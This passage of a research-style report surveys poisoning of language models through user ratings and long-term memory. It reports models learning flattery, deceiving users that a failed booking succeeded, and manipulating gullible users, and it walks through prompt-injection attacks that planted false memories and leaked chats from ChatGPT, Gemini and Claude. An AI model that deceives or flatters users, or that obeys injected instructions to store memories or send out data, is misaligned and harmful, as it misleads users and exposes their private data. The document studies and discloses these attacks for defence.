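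Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, let the attacker rewrite the answers themselves. In one test, they altered 3% of a public preference dataset so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen company, politician or political topic whenever the prompt contained a particular phrase. Across 21 models, the average increase in such mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to about 82. Larger size did not reliably protect a model, since larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family. Because the effect of size was inconsistent and the MIT training runs all used models of about the same size, it is hard to predict from those runs how a much larger model would behave.

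Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, and the effect grew much faster than the share. The curve they fitted for Llama 3 8B implies that the model would name Tesla in about 0.25% of answers with 1% of the data poisoned, and in about 4.5% with 3% poisoned. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so tripling the share also tripled the number of poisoned examples, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

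### Is one user enough?

The central claim of *LLM Hypnosis*, in its revised abstract, is that "a single unprivileged user" can cause lasting changes for everyone. One person could submit the 200 poisoned ratings used in the main experiment, but those made up 10% of the total. If a service trained on a million ratings, a 10% share would be 100,000, far more than anyone could submit by hand. The claim is plausible for a large service only if the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share.

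Hilel and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned examples at 1,000 and changing the number of ordinary ones:

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Poisoned share | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% | 73% |

Without poison, the rate in these runs was between 27% and 34%. Even against the 34% baseline, the attack added 51 percentage points in the first case and 39 in the second. The effect therefore fell by about a quarter when the share fell by almost three quarters.

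The table suggests that ordinary data slowly depletes the effect, although the poster concludes that it does not. Two data points are too few to predict what would happen among a million ordinary ratings, where 1,000 poisoned ones would be 0.1% of the total. The effect might level off or keep shrinking until nobody could detect it.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data comes from a study of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked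 with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean text. In smaller experiments, they made a model switch from English to German after a phrase, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Graf and colleagues took the figure of 250 documents in their study of comment sections from this research.

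There are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over to ratings. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' study writes the poisoned text in full, and the model learns from each word of it during pretraining. A rating adds only a single approval or disapproval to text the model has already produced, and the loss compares every change with the frozen copy. In the MIT experiment, writing the data reached 97%, while rating it reached 65% at best.

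The planted behaviour, gibberish after a rare phrase, was also very different, because the clean text had no competing examples of what should follow that phrase. A false answer to a common question has to displace the correct answer, which may appear thousands of times in the training data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

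Souly and colleagues also ran a test closer to preference tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an existing chat model, on examples that taught it to answer harmful questions only if the questions contained certain words. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

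The clean data in that test consisted mainly of harmless instructions. The researchers always included exactly as many refusals of harmful questions as poisoned examples, so the examples most relevant to the planted behaviour never outnumbered the poisoned ones. The hundredfold increase was in material on other subjects, which may be why it diluted the attack so little.

The same could explain the MIT result. If ratings about recipes and homework do little to correct a falsehood about an invented animal, the attack's success would depend on the attacker's share of the ratings on that one subject rather than their share of all ratings, much as colluding workers can decide a label when they are a majority of the people who see the item. A lone user might then succeed with an obscure subject and fail with a popular one. None of these experiments tested this directly. A direct test would add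 honest ratings on the same subject as the planted fact and measure how many it takes to cancel the attack.

Further training may also weaken a planted fact. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching behaviour slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ratings enter near the end of that process, so less training follows that could weaken their effect.

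Attackers who use ratings also have easier access. According to Anthropic, people who want to poison pretraining data are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the dataset, not by how many documents they need. Chatbot users face a lower obstacle because the company gives them the rating button. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed that ratings are used to train commercial models. But pressing the button only makes a conversation available for training, and the company still chooses which ratings to use and how to combine them.

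The MIT experiment put every poisoned rating straight into training, with no filter, no limit on how much one account could contribute and no check for repetition. Two hundred ratings from one account about the same unheard-of animal would be easy to spot, and even a simple cap on each rater's influence would remove most of them. An attacker could get round such a cap by using many fake accounts (a Sybil attack), but a single ordinary account would no longer be enough. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that providers may already have filters that would block the attack, and say that they contacted the major providers about it.

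## What companies do with ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and concluded that users' ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Although no attacker took part and users were presumably giving honest ratings, the case shows that ratings from the public were used to train a commercial model that about 500 million people were using each week.

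### How the ratings entered training

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, describes the training in more detail. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

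The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A company can change which answer scores higher just by changing how much weight it gives to ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

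The weighting would also matter to an attacker. In the MIT experiment, the model trained only on ratings. In a system like OpenAI's, other signals could counteract good ratings for a falsehood, but they might not detect one about an obscure subject.

### What the tests missed

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well on them, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault.

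Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery internally, but its release checks did not test for it. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

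### How OpenAI withdrew the update

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI tried to reduce the model's flattery by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Going back to an old version avoids the difficulties of machine unlearning, because nobody has to find out which ratings caused the fault. But it also discards any improvements in the update, and it only works if the company notices the fault while it still has a version without it. OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days because it was widespread in ordinary conversations. A false claim about a small company might go unnoticed through several updates, and by then the previous version could contain it too.

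OpenAI promised several changes to its release process. It would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and it would add tests for flattery. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it was revising how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These measures should help OpenAI catch a change in the model's general manner, but would do less to catch a planted fact.

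### A model that treats susceptible users differently

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings could produce targeted manipulation, which is harder to detect than general flattery. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In about 128,000 different opening situations, the simulated users asked for help with tasks such as booking a flight, resisting a harmful habit or thinking through a political question.

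The researchers trained the model in a loop. It talked to the simulated users, a program collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and KTO adjusted the model to favour the well-rated ones. The adjusted model then talked to users again, and so on until the ratings stopped improving. The MIT experiment used a fixed set of ratings, but in this loop the model could try new behaviour in each round, and training reinforced whatever earned approval.

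In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. They tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about harmful habits, it learned to encourage users who wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in those conversations reward such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background information, such as signs that a person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result also held when the background information did not mention gullibility. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored no worse than before the training. An A/B test that averaged ratings over all users would probably not have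 revealed the problem either.

The researchers also tried using GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of making one, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful habits, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. But it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

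The study's evidence is limited because the researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. They also acknowledge that one of the settings was unrealistic. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which involved real people and found that training on human feedback could teach a model to mislead the people judging its answers.

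The experiment did not include an attacker either. Williams and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a user could rate answers to make a model behave harmfully only when it encountered that user's profile, for example through its memory feature. If this worked, other people could use the model for months without seeing anything wrong.

### What a company keeps when someone rates an answer

Anthropic, like OpenAI, may train on a whole conversation when a user rates one answer in it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training. This does not include raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat. The five-year period dates from changes that took effect in October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy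 Policy*.

Anthropic separates the conversation from the user's ID before using it, and says it does not combine the conversation with the user's other chats. That gives some protection, but removing an email address from the record doesn't remove a name or diagnosis that the user typed. The page does not specify which employees can read the conversation.

Opting out of training does not cover these conversations. Wheeler (2025) wrote in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic could still process anything users had explicitly reported through feedback. *Feedback storage of full conversation*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, describes the same exception in Anthropic's 2026 policy.

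The exception also covers business customers. Anthropic does not normally train on their conversations, but it may do so after someone submits a rating, according to the business edition of its *Is my data used for model training?* An employee could therefore make a conversation containing a client's details available for training with a single click. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching off the rating buttons.

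In March 2025, Google said it kept Gemini apps conversations seen by human reviewers, and related feedback, for up to three years (Google, 2025). Users could not remove these copies by deleting their activity, because Google stored them separately from the account. Google has since revised that notice. According to ConductAtlas' *Feedback Data Retention and Use*, Google's terms allow its staff to review a rated answer and the conversation around it. On workplace accounts, Google saves new chats for up to 72 hours even when the history setting is off, partly to process feedback.

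### Can a model reveal the conversations people rated?

A conversation leaks through a model when someone outside the company uses the model to learn what the conversation said, or to learn that the company trained on it. Keeping a conversation for five years is not in itself a leak. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of leak in models trained on public or invented data, but none of the experiments described here recovered a real user's rated conversation from a commercial chatbot.

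*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would reproduce the data used to teach them people's preferences. The researchers had Google's Gemini Ultra write 6,554 short Python programs, and put invented file paths containing people's names into some of them. They gave a trained model the beginning of an example and checked whether it produced the rest. They counted the example as memorised if the model's text differed from the original by no more than about 10% and a model that had not trained on the example failed to match it.

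They compared three ways of using the data. The first was to fine-tune the model directly on the examples. The second was to train a separate reward model to predict which examples people would like, then use its scores for reinforcement learning. The third was IPO, a relative of DPO that learns from preferences without a reward model.

| Training method | Model | Code examples reproduced | Invented personal file paths reproduced |
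|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model | Gemini Nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Using a reward model leaks less because the main model is trained only on scores for its own answers, not on the preferred text. IPO trains the model directly on that text, and the resulting models reproduced code about as often as fine-tuned models did. But they reproduced very few of the personal file paths, so the rate for code is a poor guide to how often personal details would leak. The IPO tests also used different models, so the comparison with the other methods is less exact.

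OpenAI described training GPT-4o with reward signals and reinforcement learning, which resembles the reward-model method. If it built its ratings signal that way, the model was probably unlikely to repeat a rated conversation. But Anthropic's terms, for example, allow it to train on feedback without restricting the method. If a company trained a model to imitate well-rated conversations, the fine-tuning figures would be more relevant.

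A reward model might also make it harder to plant a fact, because it passes on so little detail. The MIT group trained directly on the ratings with KTO and DPO, without a separate reward model. Pappu and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr in which an attacker had to poison a relatively large part of the reward model's data to affect the final model. The GPT-4o update shows that a preference shared by very many raters can affect the final model through a reward model, but not that one person's story about an imaginary animal would.

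Other researchers have studied membership tests, which are meant to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The person running the test must already have the text. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where readers' votes showed which answer they preferred. Their test compares the probabilities that the tuned model and an earlier version of it assign to each answer. On Mistral 7B, the test scored 0.93 after DPO training but 0.52, hardly better than guessing, after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

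The test did much worse on film reviews, where it scored 0.56 after DPO and 0.51 after PPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the easier task. The model only had to prefer positive reviews, which it could do after a small part of the training, so learning individual examples would have helped little. They also describe their test as an upper limit on the risk, because it requires access to the model as it was before preference tuning, which someone using a closed commercial chatbot would not have.

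More recent results agree, but they come from a very small experiment. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) ran a similar test on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights after DPO training on pairs drawn from a pool of 1,000. The average score over three runs was 0.80. Adding invented examples that rewarded the model for withholding a private identifier lowered the score to between 0.60 and 0.63, though the improvement did not hold for every type of data.

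Even a perfect membership test would reveal only that a company had trained on a text the tester already had. That could matter if the text came from a chatbot for people with a particular illness, but it is usually less serious than revealing the text itself.

Pappu and colleagues may have underestimated memorisation, because they counted only near-exact copies. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues got two open models to reproduce material from the later stages of their training, including some reinforcement learning questions word for word. They found at least ten times as many matches when they looked for texts with the same meaning instead of nearly the same wording.

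Text that matches training data only in meaning may not leak personal data, though. In one example from Barbero and colleagues, the model reproduced an arithmetic question but changed four of the five answer options. A phone number altered in the same way would no longer lead to its owner. The researchers also worked with published training sets, did not test preference comparisons, and say that their method does not directly apply to closed models.

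### What companies have not disclosed about filtering

OpenAI's two explanations of the GPT-4o update don't include how much weight the ratings signal had or how many ratings it was based on. They also don't mention a limit on how many ratings one account can contribute, or any check for accounts working together. Anthropic's help pages on feedback don't describe such safeguards either. Both companies may have them, and they have good reason to keep the details from attackers. But outsiders can't judge how far the MIT result applies to ChatGPT or Claude without knowing whether a limit exists.

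Anthropic's privacy protection could also make filtering harder. A company must know which ratings came from the same account to limit each person's influence, but Anthropic removes the user's ID before it uses the feedback. It could apply a limit before removing the ID, or replace the ID with a code that still groups one person's ratings. Anthropic does not explain in its help pages whether it does either. Without such a code, it could not easily find and remove the ratings from an account it later discovered was fake.

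## False memories planted in ChatGPT and other assistants

A false note in an assistant's long-term memory can affect the next conversation, whereas a false rating has no effect until a company trains and releases a new model. Starting in 2024, security researchers used prompt injection to plant such notes in ChatGPT, and later in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying something similar to promote themselves.

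### Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT

ChatGPT stores a memory by calling a tool, a program the model can run during a conversation. It may do so because the user asked or because a detail seems worth keeping. OpenAI's software then adds the stored memories to the standing instructions the model receives in every new conversation.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger's text could trigger the same tool. *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three attempts. In the first, he mentioned a Google document that contained instructions for the assistant. ChatGPT saved each point as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. When he tried web pages, ChatGPT read the page but at first refused to store anything, and he got past this only some of the time. He concluded that OpenAI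 had quietly added a defence for web browsing, and wondered why documents and images had none.

Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat, according to press coverage quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*. He could also plant dozens of memories at once, or delete all the genuine ones. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he planted a memory that stopped ChatGPT from working in any conversation until the user removed it by hand.

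OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that strangers could add to or erase the data in a user's profile, which he considered a security failure by any normal standard. He did not know OpenAI's reasons. The company may have thought that when an assistant follows instructions in text it should ignore, that is a model error, much like bad advice, rather than a break-in. That view is harder to defend when the error leaves a false entry in someone's profile than when it ends with the conversation.

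### How a planted memory became a leak

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, which combined planted memories with an older weakness. When a chatbot displays a picture from the web, the app requests it from the server that stores it. If an attacker runs that server and gets the model to put private text in the request, the attacker receives the text. Such a leak would normally last for one conversation, but Rehberger stored the instruction to send the text as a memory. ChatGPT's Mac app then sent him everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered, in that conversation and all later ones. The picture was invisible, so the user saw nothing unusual.

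Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* gives the following timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rehberger reports that pictures can leak data from ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | OpenAI starts checking web addresses before loading pictures, but only in the web version |
| May 2024 | Rehberger reports planted memories, and OpenAI closes the report as a safety issue |
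| June 2024 | Rehberger reports the lasting leak, with a working demonstration |
| September 2024 | OpenAI fixes the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and Rehberger presents his findings on 20 September |

The December 2023 check ran in the app on the user's device, so each new app needed its own copy. It did not protect Mac users because OpenAI released the Mac and Android apps in 2024 without it.

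The September fix stopped the app from sending conversations to the attacker's server, but web pages and documents could still store memories. Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly. An attacker could still mislead a user by planting false memories about her health or finances, since this harm doesn't require any data to leave the app.

### Tenable and the model that reads the web

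By the time the security company Tenable examined ChatGPT, OpenAI had a better defence against malicious web pages. A second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, opened pages for ChatGPT. A malicious page could take control of SearchGPT but couldn't get private data from it, because SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation.

SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, but its findings went back into the conversation, where ChatGPT read them. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes how researchers got SearchGPT to include instructions in its findings. ChatGPT followed them, even though it had never opened the page itself, and could be made to store a memory that leaked private data with every later answer. Tenable found that both the user's memories and chat history were at risk.

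The victim might only have asked for a summary of a legitimate article. In one test, Tenable put the instructions in the comment section of a blog it had set up. The researchers also found a way to hide the injected text from the user when ChatGPT displayed its answer. To get data out, they used links from Bing, which OpenAI's address check always accepted, including those that redirect to other sites.

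Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o. It confirmed that several of the weaknesses also affected GPT-5, but its published demonstration of the planted memory shows only GPT-4o.

OpenAI was slow to respond. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that the company repeatedly referred the researchers to its bug bounty programme, which they said they could not use. They sent a full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for updates six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025, but the timeline shows no answer to these requests. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) shows a similar lack of response about the flaw in the address check.

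OpenAI did fix another flaw that Tenable found. Anyone can create a link that opens ChatGPT with a question already typed in, and ChatGPT used to submit the question as soon as the page loaded. One click could therefore send someone's assistant an instruction, such as to remember something. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), Tenable reported the flaw in April 2025, and OpenAI said by the end of the month that every user had the fix. Tenable found in May that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission.

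### Has OpenAI fixed the problem?

OpenAI has made it much harder to get data out of ChatGPT, but it does not appear to have announced that outside text can no longer create memories. In December 2026, Tenable's advisory on planted memories still described the flaw as unpatched, but the advisory's timeline stops in March 2025, so that description may be out of date.

The leaks are better documented. In 2025 Rehberger showed that an attacker could obtain a user's past conversations as well as future ones, because ChatGPT had begun to receive details of recent chats along with its standing instructions. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he used a gap in the address check that he had reported in October 2024, and OpenAI had still not told him whether the gap was fixed.

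OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025 and later published a paper about it. ChatGPT may now open an address freely if OpenAI's web crawler has already found it. An address that the model has just made up does not qualify, since it might contain the user's private data. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called this a significant improvement, but noted that small amounts of information could still get out and that the paper did not claim to solve prompt injection.

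In September 2025, after OpenAI had tightened ChatGPT's defences, the security company Radware found a way round them. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected services such as Gmail. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service, it could not use memory in the same chat. But Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that ChatGPT could still read a planted memory first and then open the user's mailbox because of it. Attackers could plant the memory through a file that the user shared with ChatGPT.

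Radware also altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading and harmful medical advice. This attack did not require leaking any data. Radware reported in its timeline that OpenAI fixed "the vulnerability" on 16 December 2025, but did not specify there whether the fix prevents shared files from changing memories.

### Gemini and Claude

Other companies' assistants have had the same weakness. Google had restricted Gemini's use of sensitive tools while it read untrusted material such as incoming emails and shared documents. In 2025 Rehberger bypassed the restriction and planted lasting memories, as OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reported.

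In April 2026, he tested Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after its release, using a new account with no history. He asked Claude to analyse an image of a puzzle that also contained false details about the user. In five of ten attempts, Claude stored these details, including that the user was a 43-year-old NASA astronaut. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Two 2026 benchmarks measured such rates more systematically.

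In all ten attempts in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Claude's written reasoning either identified a possible prompt injection or questioned whether it should store the details, but in half of them Claude saved the false memory anyway. This result casts doubt on any defence that relies on the model to spot an attack.

Claude's standing instructions also forbid it to store commands word for word. Rehberger found commands harder to plant than facts in reasoning models such as Opus. If the rule works, it protects users' privacy better than the accuracy of Claude's memory, because the lasting leaks depended on stored commands, while a false fact is only a statement about the user. Rehberger had reported the weakness to Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue, as OpenAI had done two years earlier, and invited him to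 write to another address, where he got no reply.

### Companies that plant praise of themselves

Rehberger, Tenable and Radware attacked their own accounts to demonstrate a weakness, while Microsoft looked for attempts on real users. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* reports "more than a dozen" industries, including finance, health and legal services. The summary at the top of the report gives slightly different figures, "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, which Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* repeated.

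The links are typically attached to a button for summarising a page on a company's website. Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the summary, the request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or, in the most aggressive cases, to store a whole paragraph of advertising copy. Because the request arrives in the user's message box, a defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted would miss it.

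Microsoft found that all the prompts came from real businesses, not hackers or scammers. One of the businesses sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where bad advice could do the most harm, and one promoted a site whose address was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored anything, or whether any assistant then recommended a company it would not otherwise have chosen. Microsoft did demonstrate, with a fictional website, that a click could make an assistant store the site in its memories as a trusted source. It acknowledges that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft's Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described. The report's accounts of a business ruined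 by cryptocurrency and a child exposed to an unsafe game are hypothetical.

Microsoft calls the technique "already widespread", but that is hard to judge from 31 companies without knowing how much email the researchers reviewed. The true number of companies could well be higher, because the researchers looked at links in email and most such buttons are on websites.

Planting praise might even backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic as advisers on wireless earbuds, and added to a blog post they consulted an explicit order to recommend one brand. The order suppressed recommendations of that brand. But the models read it in a retrieved page, and they might treat the same claim differently if it were stored as a user's preference.

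### Where promotion ends and attack begins

Microsoft traced the prompts to free tools that marketers share openly, including one based on a method that the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt published in June 2025. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) presents the method as a response to falling traffic from Google and compares it to building an email list. Yesilyurt argued that readers already share articles with friends, so websites might as well help them share articles with their assistants. Yesilyurt answered the objection that this was gaming the system by saying that every website in a search index was already feeding AI models. But the article also suggests that shops run such a campaign before Black Friday, so that their brands are already in customers' assistants when customers start asking what to buy.

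The consultant Casey Markee made a more careful case in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* in April 2026, agreeing with Microsoft that hidden instructions are deceptive. But he argues that most bloggers' buttons only fill in a request that the reader can see, edit or ignore, which makes them more like a bookmark than an attack. The resulting memory belongs to one reader and doesn't change the model or anyone else's answers.

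Markee also doubts that the buttons help sites much. He knows of no evidence that they improve a site's search ranking or make assistants cite the site more often at scale. Visits from ChatGPT to one popular food blog with such buttons rose from 232 to 1,835 between comparable periods a year apart, but he does not credit the buttons alone, and ChatGPT's growing popularity could explain much of the increase. The blog's readers mostly used the buttons for cooking, clicking 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary.

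Markee and Microsoft agree about hidden text but disagree about visible requests. Markee approves of a button that asks an assistant to summarise a recipe and to associate the site with expertise in that kind of cooking. Microsoft includes similar requests among its examples of poisoning. Markee judges a request by whether the reader could have read it, while Microsoft puts more weight on whether the reader understood and agreed to its lasting effect.

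Microsoft's standard seems the better one for a button labelled only as a summary, because a reader who wants a summary has no reason to look for a second request. These entries also differ from bookmarks because they record the company's own claim to be an expert or a trusted source, rather than the reader's wish to find the page again. A button labelled "Remember this site" that stored only that the reader liked it would be hard to call an attack.

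### Can the user see, understand and delete the entry?

In each case, the user could have found the planted entry in the assistant's settings and deleted it. The cases differ in how likely the user was to notice the entry and how much deleting it would have helped.

| Case | See | Understand | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts in ChatGPT (Embrace The Red) | Yes, and a notice appeared when ChatGPT stored them | Yes, if the user read them | Yes |
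| Lasting leak from the Mac app (Embrace The Red) | The entry, but not the picture that carried the data | Only if she recognised the entry as an order | Yes, but the attacker kept what he had already received |
| Memory planted through SearchGPT (Tenable) | A notice appeared, but the attacker could hide the text behind it | Only if she recognised the entry as an order | Yes, with the same limit |
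| Altered medical history (Radware) | The altered entry | Only if she remembered the original | Yes, but she would have to restore the correct history |
| Promotional memories (Microsoft) | The entry, and the request if she read it | Hard, because it looks like her own preference | Yes |

In the early cases, users' best protection was the notice that ChatGPT had updated its memory. Rehberger advised users to click on it every time, but it also appeared for ordinary memories, so they had good reason to stop paying attention to it.

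Microsoft advises people to delete any memories they don't remember creating, but this would be difficult to follow in ChatGPT. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them on its own initiative. A user who deleted everything she hadn't asked for would lose almost all of her memories. About 84% were directly based on what the user had told ChatGPT, but the rest might look unfamiliar even though nobody had planted them. 52% contained psychological insights about the user, which are harder to check than an age or a job.

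Newer designs are even harder to inspect. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Dreaming, a memory system that updates what ChatGPT remembers as time passes, according to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026). *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the system builds a profile that can include things the user never typed. The updates may help with false entries that go out of date, but a planted claim merged into a broader description of the user would be harder to recognise than a separate note.

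Deletion has also become less direct. A memory summary can survive for up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat it came from, according to *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). Switching memory off does not delete past chats, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the user's history if she switches memory back on. If one of those chats contains the attacker's text, the false memory could return.

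## How often planted memories take hold: two benchmarks of 2026

Rehberger got Claude to store a false memory in five of ten attempts, which shows that it can happen but is weak evidence of how often. Two benchmarks (standard sets of tests) from 2026 give better estimates. MPBench, which Dash and colleagues published in June, contains 3,240 test cases and covers two agents. MemoryDojo, from November, tests agents on up to 60 tasks in a row to measure how long a single planted text keeps affecting them.

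### The stages of memory poisoning

A planted memory does harm only if the agent stores it, its meaning survives any rewriting, the agent retrieves it during a later task, and it then changes what the agent does.

The second stage exists because many memory systems don't keep text as they received it. They extract facts, shorten them and merge them with older notes, which can make a planted memory weaker or stronger. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that describes a payment procedure valid until 30 June. If the agent's note leaves out the date, the agent may still follow the procedure in July and pay into an obsolete account. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a system has condensed a poisoned note into a general lesson, the note can gain priority in later searches and look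 more authoritative. It also cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. In the same way, an agent could record an honest user's tentative correction as fact.

Chen and colleagues measured how many planted memories got through each stage. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model:

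| Stage reached | Average share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote something to memory | 91.1% |
| The memory contained the planted meaning | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieved it in a later task | 76.1% |
| The agent acted on it | 53.7% |
| The harmful outcome followed | 50.3% |

The largest drop came after retrieval, when the agent had the planted memory in its context but did not follow it.

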